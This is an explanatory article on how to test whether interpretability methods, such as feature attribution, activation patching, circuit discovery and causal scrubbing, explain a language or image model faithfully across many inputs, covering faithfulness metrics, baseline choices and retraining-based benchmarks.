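# Testing whether interpretability methods explain a model reliably across many inputs

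## What is being tested and why one good example is not enough

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A language model calculates its outputs using millions or billions of learned numbers. Reading those numbers one by one does not explain how the model works, so researchers have built methods that produce more usable explanations. Feature attribution scores each part of an input (a word, a pixel, a column of a table) by how much it contributed to one output. Circuit discovery identifies the parts of the network that carry out a given task.

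Researchers tend to present both kinds of method with a handful of examples in which the explanation looks sensible, which is weak evidence that the method is reliable. An evaluator wants to know whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model does, and whether it stays faithful over a whole set of inputs. Researchers disagree on how to measure faithfulness.

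### Scores for the words of a sentence

A language model that reads "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are" rather than "is". An attribution method might give "keys" a score of +2.0, "cabinet" a score of −0.5 and the other words scores close to zero (these numbers are invented). According to these scores, the plural noun pushed the model towards "are", and the singular noun just before the verb pushed it slightly towards "is".

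Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe a standard recipe for such scores. The model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. Write x for that vector, and x′ for the vector at the same place in a baseline, the input that stands in for the word's absence. Then

score = (x − x′) · g

where g is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the word's vector changes. The recipe multiplies how far the word is from its stand-in by how sensitive the output is at that spot. If the baseline is "The key on the cabinet", every word except "keys" scores exactly zero, because nothing else differs. A blank baseline lets "cabinet" have a score too. So the scores mean something only relative to the baseline.

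### A circuit inside GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit concerns a small grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI). A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, does this. They measured its success by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

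GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a block called an MLP. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another, while an MLP transforms the information at a single position. The heads and MLPs are the model's components. Each component reads the running sum of earlier components' outputs and adds its own, so it can in principle influence any later component. Each such connection is called an edge, and Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in this model. A circuit is a subset of the components and edges proposed as the part of the model that carries out the task.

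Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 heads follow a procedure a person could carry out by hand: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. One group of heads detects the repetition at the second "John". Another group passes this information to the last word of the prompt, where it steers the "name mover" heads away from "John" so that they copy "Mary" to the output.

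The circuit on its own reached 87% of the full model's average logit difference, but it did not fully explain the model's behavior. When the researchers disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps between the two as large as 3.09, nearly the size of the effect they set out to explain.

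### One prompt, three runs

To find out what a component does, researchers replace its output with a value that carries no information about the current input and see how the model's output changes. This is called ablation. The value can be zero or an average over many inputs. In activation patching, it comes from running the model on another input, called the counterfactual input.

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook for a software library, includes a pair of prompts that shows the procedure with real numbers.

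The clean run uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". GPT-2 small scores "Mary" 3.34 higher than "John", and the software stores every component's output. The counterfactual run changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct next word. The model then scores "Mary" 3.20 lower than "John".

In the patched run, the researcher runs the clean prompt again but replaces one component's output with the stored value from the counterfactual run, and the model recomputes everything downstream. If the difference stays near 3.34, swapping that component alone had little or no effect on this pair. If it moves towards −3.20, the component was carrying information about who gives and who receives.

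The swap can also go the other way, restoring clean values in the counterfactual run. Nanda did this in *Attribution Patching* with almost the same pair of prompts, one layer and one word position at a time. In the early layers, the decisive information is at the name after the comma, the only word that differs between the two prompts. It moves to the last word around layers 7 and 8, the same layers where Wang and colleagues had found the heads that pass it on.

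*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that breaking a clean run shows which components the model needs for its answer, while repairing a counterfactual run shows which components are enough to restore it. Suppose the answer depends on components A and B both working. Breaking A alone ruins the answer, but repairing A alone does nothing because B is still wrong. If either component would do, breaking one is harmless and repairing one is enough.

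The choice of counterfactual also limits what patching can find. The pair above differs only in who gives the bag, so it cannot reveal how the model determines that a name should come next. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves the two candidate names with nearly equal logits. On their prompts, the average logit difference falls from 3.80 to 0.03.

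### Scoring a whole circuit

Testing a circuit means patching everything outside it at once. If the circuit really does the work, the model should go on behaving as before. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a shared benchmark for interpretability methods, express the result as

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here f is the normalised faithfulness, m is the task score (usually the average logit difference), C is the circuit, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. If the circuit scores 3, the empty model −1 and the full model 4, then f = (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the full model's gain over the empty model. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers none of that gain, and 1 means it matches the full model's score.

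The subtraction matters because the score being subtracted is often far from zero. In another of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, GPT-2 small completes phrases such as "Tirana, the capital of". It scores 6.12 on the real prompts and −6.72 on the counterfactual ones. A circuit that scored 0 on this task would favor neither the right country nor the wrong one, but its f would still be 0.52. A higher f is not always better, either. Some heads in the IOI task reduce the model's preference for the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can have an f above 1 while describing the model less accurately.

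### How EAP-IG produces a circuit

Patching 32,491 edges one at a time on every prompt is slow, and larger models have far more edges. Nanda proposed using gradients to estimate every edge's effect at once. Hanna and colleagues refined this idea into edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which works in four steps.

1. Score each edge on each input. The score is (a′ − a) · g, where a is the sending component's output on the clean prompt and a′ its output on the counterfactual one. The gradient g measures how strongly the task loss responds to the receiving component's input. A gradient taken at the clean prompt alone can be flat even when the full swap would matter a great deal, so EAP-IG averages it over several blends of the two prompts, five in the original experiments.
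2. Average each edge's scores over the inputs.
3. Keep the top edges, ranked by size regardless of sign, so that edges which hurt performance can enter the circuit too. A variant starts from the output and works backwards, always adding the largest-scoring edge that connects to what it already has.
4. Test the result by patching every edge outside the circuit and computing f.

The method is similar to the one for scoring words, but it scores edges instead and replaces the baseline with a counterfactual prompt. Mueller and colleagues found that it performed best on average among the methods they compared, but it is still an approximation. On IOI, with logit difference as the measure, Hanna and colleagues found that its circuits leveled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

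The averaging in step 2 also discards how an edge's scores vary across prompts. An edge that scores 0.3 on each of three prompts ranks the same as one that scores 0.9, 0 and 0, because both average 0.3. An edge that scores 0.5, −0.5 and 0 averages 0 and drops out, even though it mattered on two of the three prompts.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether an explanation "works" may be asking whether it is right for a particular input, whether the method gives right explanations on most inputs, or whether one explanation covers the whole task. A yes to one of these questions does not answer the others.

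Feature attribution gives each input its own scores, which aren't expected to fit other inputs, so a test needs to establish how often the method gets them right. Circuit papers usually offer one circuit for an entire task, so the pressing question is how many of the task's inputs it covers. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) describes the difference in statistical terms. Exact patching determines an edge's effect for a given input and counterfactual, whereas a circuit for the task is an estimate from a sample of inputs, and edge scores vary considerably across that sample.

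*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that the model completed correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean groups, depending on whether the receiver's name comes first or second in the opening clause. One of the name movers works in both groups but receives markedly different signals in each. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits grouped by surface wording instead. An explanation could therefore be right for every prompt it was checked on and still not describe the task.

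How prompts are grouped also depends on the model and the method. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that in the much larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its clustering method put both name orders together, while passive sentences and prompts with three people each formed a separate cluster. However, different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found circuits with different edges that did the same job on a copying task.

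A measurement on a single prompt can partly reflect factors unrelated to the task. Nanda points out that GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about 1 in favour of "John" over "Mary", regardless of who gave what to whom. That is a third of the usual logit difference, and it cancels only when the researcher also runs the prompt with the roles reversed. The eight prompts listed in TransformerLens have an average logit difference of 3.55, close to the figure Wang and colleagues got from 100,000 prompts, but the individual values run from 1.72 to 5.77. The difference is 1.72 when Sid gives Dan an apple and 5.28 when Dan gives Sid the apple. A head that contributes 1 point would account for more than half of the effect in the first sentence and less than a fifth in the second.

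A single example is still useful as a starting point. TransformerLens recommends starting from one, then checking that the analysis generalises. *PatchLens* (2026) reports that in research practice, a patching experiment sweeps over many prompt pairs. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that even then, the result holds only for the kind of prompts in the sweep.

### How a poor method gets a good gallery

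Suppose one attribution method explains a model correctly on 90% of inputs and another does so on only 10%. The inventor of each method runs it on 50 inputs and looks for three convincing examples to show in a figure.

| | Right on 9 in 10 | Right on 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least three right cases among 50 inputs | practically 100% | 89% |
| Chance that three inputs drawn at random are all right | 73% | 0.1% |

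Both inventors can very probably find three cases for the figure where their method works, so a reader who sees only those cases cannot tell which method is better. Drawing the three at random would nearly always expose the bad method. Adding more hand-picked cases helps much less, because the inventor can search a larger pool.

Random samples also have to be reasonably large. A method that is right on 18 of 20 randomly drawn inputs has an estimated success rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 97%.

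The example is easier than a real case in one respect, because the inventors can recognise a correct explanation when they see one. With a real model they usually cannot, and they pick the cases that match their expectations. If the model answers "Mary" for an odd reason, a faithful explanation will look odd too, and that is the explanation they are most likely to leave out of the figure.

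## Choosing a criterion when the true explanation is unknown

Nobody can look up the true reason a trained model produced an output, so an evaluator has to judge explanations by a substitute criterion. The choice of criterion can determine which explanation is rated best.

### Why human agreement does not show faithfulness

When the true explanation is unknown, an evaluator can use human judgement instead, either by asking people whether an explanation makes sense or by comparing the words it highlights with the words people would highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that these checks measure plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation looks, rather than faithfulness, meaning whether it matches the model's reasoning. Anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

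Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, measured both properties. The researchers compared the scores from several attribution methods with passages that annotators had marked as supporting each answer. They then deleted the top-scoring words and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. On articles about clinical trials, attention weights (the weights a network uses to combine information from different words) agreed well with the annotators (0.506 on a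 scale from 0 to 1, against 0.014 for random scores). Yet deleting the words with the most attention changed the model's confidence no more than deleting random words did. Gradient scores hardly agreed with the annotators (0.016), but deleting their top words lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.046.

That model was poor at its task, which may be why all the effects were small. A much more accurate model showed a similar split on movie reviews. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, agreed less with human judgments than attention did (0.280 against 0.417), but deleting its top words had a larger effect (0.187 against 0.129). On a fact-checking dataset, LIME scored higher than attention on both measures. Plausibility and faithfulness can therefore coincide, but an evaluator can't infer one from the other.

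### Testing what follows from an explanation

When the true explanation is unknown, researchers can work out what the model should do if a proposed explanation is right, and then check. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges explanations by whether they help someone predict the effect of editing a prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma model makes a coding error, and the proposed explanation is that the parameter names mislead it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The researchers can make that edit, sample 30 responses and count how many still contain the error.

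One evaluation used such experiments to test three tools that read a model's internal activations. An AI agent saw a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. Agents with a tool did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never the causal link between them.

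When the true explanation is unknown, most tests rely on an assumption about how explanations relate to behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature. The first is that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. The second is that a model reasons similarly when similar inputs lead to similar outputs, so an explanation that changes much between such inputs would be suspect. The third, which often underlies tests of word and pixel scores, is that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. They don't necessarily endorse the third, and it fails whenever features interact.

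Stability alone is not enough. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that a method that gives every input the same explanation is perfectly stable, so they pair stability with a measure of how well the scores predict the model's responses.

### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Write f(x) for the model's score on input x, such as the probability of the class it predicted, and φ for the list of attribution scores, one per feature. Yeh and colleagues define

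infidelity = average over I of [φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

where I is a change to the input. The term φ · I multiplies each feature's score by the amount the feature changed and adds up the results, which gives the predicted change in output. The bracket subtracts the actual change. Lower infidelity is better, and zero means that the scores predicted every change exactly.

Yeh and colleagues proved that the evaluator's choice of which input changes to average over determines which attribution method is optimal. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the gradient is optimal. Setting features to zero one at a time favors occlusion, which scores a feature by the effect of removing it. Removing groups of features with a particular weighting favors Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*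 (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the methods define importance differently.

Some explanations only select features, without scoring them. For a selected set R, DeYoung and colleagues define

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when it sees only the selected features, so lower is better, despite the name. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed, so higher is better. Applying either metric to attribution scores requires choosing how many top features to select. DeYoung and colleagues first set that number to the average length of the passages people had marked, so the results still depended partly on human judgement. To compare attribution methods, they averaged over five cut-offs, from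 the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse a ranking. Take an invented model with three features:

| Features present | Model's score |
|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1 |
| b and c | 0.9 |
| a and c | 0.6 |
| a alone | 0.5 |
| b alone | 0.1 |

The explanation {a} has a sufficiency of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a comprehensiveness of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The explanation {b} has a sufficiency of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and a comprehensiveness of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. {a} is better on sufficiency, where lower is better, and {b} is better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Feature a alone gives an output of 0.5, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.1 because b and c together give 0.9. Feature b alone gives only 0.1, but removing it lowers the output by 0.4.

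Infidelity doesn't break the tie, because which feature it favors depends on what the evaluator removes. If the evaluator removes a and b one at a time, infidelity is zero only when a scores 0.1 and b scores 0.4. If the evaluator instead removes everything except a, and then everything except b, infidelity is zero only when a's score is 0.4 higher than b's.

### What a criterion consists of

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break a criterion down into the comparisons it makes, a rule for assessing each comparison and a rule for combining the assessments. They rewrite eight published criteria in this form, including these four:

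| Criterion | Input compared with the original | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The input after a random change | Squared error of the predicted change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with a random group of features replaced | Actual change, paired with the group's total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the selected features | Drop in score | Average (of one comparison) |
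| Sufficiency | The selected features alone | Drop in score, where less is better | Average (of one comparison) |

They also build a small model with four on-off features and compare three attributions of the same output. One attribution is best by infidelity, another by sufficiency, and the third by comprehensiveness. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

In their view, faithfulness is not fully specified. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but a list of features could mean either that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Which meaning applies has to be decided by how the explanation will be used.

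Shanklin and colleagues use loan refusals as their test case. US law requires lenders who refuse credit to give the applicant the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that starts with the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide this gap among factors such as credit history, then reports the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to ranking possible notices by a version of faithfulness correlation, and then look for reasons to accept each choice made in defining that version.

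A reference profile near the approval threshold is fairly easy to justify. A notice explains why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it, and the official guidance lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, though its published illustration uses a profile at the favorable 75th percentile of every predictor.

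Interactions between factors are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default (a rescaled probability) by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either unlisted factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

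Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can miss factors that interact. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear responsible in the ranking. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions.

Other researchers draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who found that some of these metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and Azzolin and colleagues, who doubt that faithfulness is a sensible design goal for some networks that process graphs. But unreliable measurement can't fully explain the disagreement. Every number in the example with a, b and c is exact, and the ranking still reverses, so the evaluator would have to choose a criterion even with perfect measurements.

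A metric still has to be sound when the definition is incomplete. If a score changes when the calculation is repeated, or mostly reflects the model failing on a corrupted input, specifying the explanation's purpose won't fix it. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some decisions, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, may be part of the definition in one setting and a source of measurement error in another. It seems sensible to choose the criterion based on the intended use before seeing any results, and only then to test how reliably it can be measured, because a developer who chooses afterwards can pick the most flattering criterion.

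### Three requirements for a circuit

Circuits raise the same issue, because part of a model can be enough for a task without being everything the model uses for it. Wang and colleagues set three requirements for their IOI circuit. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit, and K any group of components within the circuit.

Sufficiency, which they call faithfulness, requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small: the circuit alone should score about as well as the model.

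Completeness requires |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| to be small for every possible K. Damaging the circuit and damaging the model in the same place should have the same result. (In work on feature attribution, "completeness" usually has an unrelated meaning, namely that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.)

Minimality means that the circuit C has no unnecessary components. For each component v in C, there must be some set K of other components in C for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

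Wang and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a model that has two separate circuits, C1 and C2, either of which can do the same job alone. Suppose the model scores 3, but scores 0 with both circuits disabled. C1 alone scores 3, so it is sufficient. Now let K be the whole of C1. Removing K from C1 leaves an empty circuit, which scores 0. Removing K from the model leaves C2 intact, so the model still scores 3. The gap of 3 shows that C1 is incomplete.

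Including both circuits fixes that, but then removing a single component of C1 has no effect, because C2 compensates. The definition of minimality therefore lets the evaluator remove a group K first. If K is C2, removing the component then lowers the score from 3 to 0, which shows that the component contributes.

In GPT-2 small, choosing by sufficiency alone would have led to the wrong circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). The full circuit scored 0.46 below the model, while a simpler version came within 0.1. The simpler version left out the heads that take over when the name movers fail and the heads that push against the right answer. When the researchers removed random groups of heads, or all heads of one type, from both the model and the circuits, the model did much better than the simpler circuit but about as well as the full one.

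In the targeted search for damaging groups, the simple circuit's gaps were about as large as the full circuit's. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible groups, too many to test, so a claim of completeness depends on how well the search finds the damaging ones. Every head in the full circuit passed the minimality test, but some contributed as little as 1% of the model's logit difference.

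*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) avoids the search by requiring only that the model fail at the task when the whole circuit is removed. C1 also fails this test, because C2 can still perform the task after C1 is removed.

### Testing what a component represents

A circuit can meet all these requirements while researchers misunderstand what its components do. In the IOI explanation, certain heads detect a repeated name, but deleting those heads shows only that they matter. To test a component's proposed role, researchers can swap its output between inputs that it should process in the same way.

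*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, illustrates the method with a network that receives three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines their results, so the third number and another component, C, should be irrelevant.

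1. Run the network on (5, 6, 7) and record its answer. If the hypothesis is right, A passes on the fact that the first number is greater than 3.
2. Pick another input on which A should pass on the same fact. (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also greater than 3.
3. Run the network on (8, 0, 4) and store A's output.
4. Run it on (5, 6, 7) again with the stored output in place of A's own, and let D recompute.
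5. Compare the answers. If they differ, A was carrying something else that D uses, perhaps the exact size of the first number or some information about the second.

B's replacement has to come from an input whose second number is greater than 3, which rules out (8, 0, 4). C's replacement can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps together, working back from the output to the input, and repeats this over many inputs. It then measures the share of the model's performance that remains. For a small network that checks whether brackets balance, Redwood Research defined 100% as the intact model's performance and 0% as its performance on shuffled labels. The model kept 88% and 84% of its performance under two partial versions of the hypothesis, and 72% under the combined version, which specified more of the mechanism.

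A more precise hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more ways to fail. A hypothesis that permitted no swaps would keep 100% of the performance but explain nothing, so these percentages are hard to compare unless the hypotheses are equally detailed. They are more useful for improving a single hypothesis. Redwood Research also studied induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The standard account kept only 35% of the performance. The researchers then revised it to let the heads match three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than one, and added some further routes for information. The revised account kept 86%.

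A false hypothesis can still pass when two features always occur together in the data, because swaps cannot show which of them a component detects. Leaving out components that hurt performance can also inflate the result, just as it can inflate a circuit's normalised faithfulness.

Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its creators, later said this was because it was awkward to implement and made explanations look bad, which he thinks they are. He now thinks faithful explanations of realistic models are out of reach, and would judge interpretability methods by how much they help with practical tasks. In a reply, another commenter listed several successful uses on very small models.

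### Swaps that should change the answer

In the swap above, the answer should stay the same, and it would also stay the same if A did nothing. An interchange intervention can rule that out by using two inputs that should look different to the component. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first adds two of them and stores the result in a hidden unit called L3. On [1, 3, 5] the network outputs 9, and on [4, 5, 6] it outputs 15. The researcher runs [1, 3, 5] again with L3's value from the other input. If the hypothesis is right, the stored sum changes from 4 to 9 and the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. Other hypotheses lead to other outputs:

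| What L3 holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 14 |
| The third number | 10 |
| The complete sum | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network gives the output the hypothesis implies after internal activations from one input are swapped into the network's run on the other. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and counted only the pairs where the swap should change the answer. Geiger (2025) later brought activation patching, circuit analysis and causal scrubbing into the same mathematical framework.

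High accuracy on interchange tests can be misleading if the researcher has too much freedom in deciding where the network stores a variable. A model may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often train a map between the neurons' activations and the variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that with a sufficiently complex map, interchange tests reach near-perfect accuracy even on models that can't do the task. In that case, the structure comes from the map rather than the network. The paper recommends checking whether a map still works on data it was not trained on.

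Low accuracy is ambiguous too. If a hypothesis is exactly right for 80% of inputs and every swap involving any other input fails, random pairs would give an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which can look like a mediocre explanation of all inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) offers a way to distinguish these cases. It groups the inputs that the model answers correctly according to which pairs can be swapped successfully, then trains a classifier to predict a new input's group. Jacovi and Goldberg called for something similar in 2020. They expected no explanation method to be faithful everywhere, and wanted evaluators to identify the inputs on which a method can be trusted.

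## Choosing what to put in place of a removed part

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both require the model's score on an input with part of it removed, but most networks can't process an incomplete input. An image classifier needs a number for every pixel, and an attention head needs a value from every earlier component. The evaluator therefore has to replace the removed part, and different replacements can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation.

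### Deletion and insertion curves

Rather than stop at a fixed cut-off, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, followed the model's score through the whole removal. Their deletion curve takes four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of an image by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked few percent with a baseline, and record the probability that the model still gives to its original answer.
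3. Replace the next few percent, and go on until only the baseline is left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A small area means the probability fell early, so the ranking began with the pixels that mattered. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a photo shows a goldfish, and the evaluator removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. One method's ranking gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, for an area of 0.29. Another's gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, for an area of 0.56, so the first method scores better.

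The insertion curve starts from an image that is all baseline and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues used different baselines for the insertion and deletion curves. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges, because the classifier could mistake an oval patch of pixels revealed on a plain canvas for a balloon. They used a constant color for deletion because a good classifier can still recognize what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

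### How the baseline changes the ranking

Every common baseline has some drawback:

| Baseline | What fills the gap | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Zero or another constant | Creates hard edges, and barely changes pixels that were already close to it |
| Mean | The average color of the dataset or the image | Also creates hard edges |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the region | Leaves clues behind |
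| Noise | Random values | Creates textures that no photo has |
| Inpainting | A generative model's guess at what was there | Can put the evidence back |

In *Back to the Baseline*, a manuscript released in December 2025, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested 11 baselines on 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The deletion ranking of attribution methods varied widely with the baseline, so a researcher could pick a baseline that favored a particular method. The insertion ranking was much steadier. They also tested nine baselines on 6,000 explanations of a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier. The deletion ranking was just as unreliable there, and the insertion ranking also varied somewhat.

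Even in a linear model, the choice of replacement can change which feature appears more important. Take a model whose output is 3a + b, and an input with a = 1 and b = 5. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so b appears more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by an average of 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, so a appears more important. Setting features to zero therefore favors methods that multiply the gradient by the feature's value, while adding noise favors methods that use the gradient alone. Picard and colleagues generalize this result to linear models. They state it in terms of the lowest deletion score, but noise that is always positive raises the output in this example, so the result makes more sense for the size of the change.

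### Inputs the model has never seen

Removing part of an image can lower the model's confidence because the evidence is gone, or because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. The model's response to such off-distribution inputs may have little to do with how it handles ordinary ones.

Picard and colleagues estimated how far off-distribution each damaged image was by comparing the classifier's internal representation of it with the nearest one from ordinary images. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was far off-distribution, as expected when insertion starts with no image at all. Most of the deletion score came from steps where the image was still fairly normal. Insertion's steadier ranking is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because insertion may mainly reward methods that return the model to familiar inputs quickly.

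None of the 11 baselines removed information well without making the images strange. The classifier confidently labeled several images that contained only the baseline.

Inpainting produces realistic images, but it can put back the feature that the evaluator removed. Suppose a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation highlights the snow, the evaluator removes it, and the inpainting model paints in more snow. The classifier's prediction doesn't change, so the correct explanation gets a bad score.

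Picard and colleagues propose computing a baseline for each classifier by searching for an image that brings the activations feeding its last layer as close to zero as possible. This baseline gave a better balance between removing information and staying familiar to the classifier, although the search may not find the best one.

### Retraining on damaged data

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced remove and retrain (ROAR), which replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the mean color. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, so that they are no longer unusual inputs, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random pixels, the top-ranked pixels held more useful information than the random ones.

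One experiment shows why retraining matters. The original network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photos correctly, but only 0.5% after 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so the original network failed even though the damaged images still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

Under ROAR, several popular methods did no better than a random ranking, including plain gradients and integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input). Two methods that combine the scores from many noisy copies of an image did much better. The comparison took a lot of computation, because Hooker and colleagues built 540 modified datasets and trained five networks for each combination of method and removal level.

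A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and their demonstration on artificial data illustrates it. They generated 16 features, of which only four carried information about the answer, and ranked them exactly backwards, with the uninformative features first. Without retraining, removing the 12 uninformative features quickly ruined a linear model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone, which they count as a success for ROAR. But the 12 features contain the same noise that obscures the signal in the other four, and a least-squares model can use them to subtract that noise, so the original model probably did rely on them. ROAR shows which features a retrained model can do without, but the existing model may still use them.

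ROAR also can't score a single explanation, because the retrained network's accuracy depends on all the damaged images together. Its scores can improve for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that blurring attribution maps before running the benchmark improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the network. This is probably because blurring leads the benchmark to remove connected regions, which are harder to reconstruct than scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photos, removing half of the pixels at random left the retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same total size left it with 28%.

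### Training the model to expect gaps

The other solution is to show the model damaged inputs during training, so that the evaluator can test that same model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) did this in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* when they trained RoBERTa, a language model, to classify texts. In half of the examples in each training batch, they replaced a random share of the words, from none to all, with a mask token. To score an explanation, they masked the top-ranked words in stages, recalculating the ranking each time, and checked whether performance fell further than when they masked random words. They also ran a statistical test for unusual activations at each stage. Such a test can detect off-distribution inputs but can't prove that there are none.

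Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the idea to pretraining. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring masked words, so a mask comes to mean missing information at that position. They count an intervention as valid only if training covered the states it creates. They compute word scores with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline, and say that the model was trained on every state along the path from mask to word. That seems too strong, because the path runs through blends of mask and word, and the model sees only one or the other at each position in training.

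However, developers have to plan for the test before they train the model. Standard language models that learn only to predict the next word have no such baseline. Steerling-8B's average benchmark results come within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The model also has a built-in layer of human-readable concepts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

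### Replacement values inside a network

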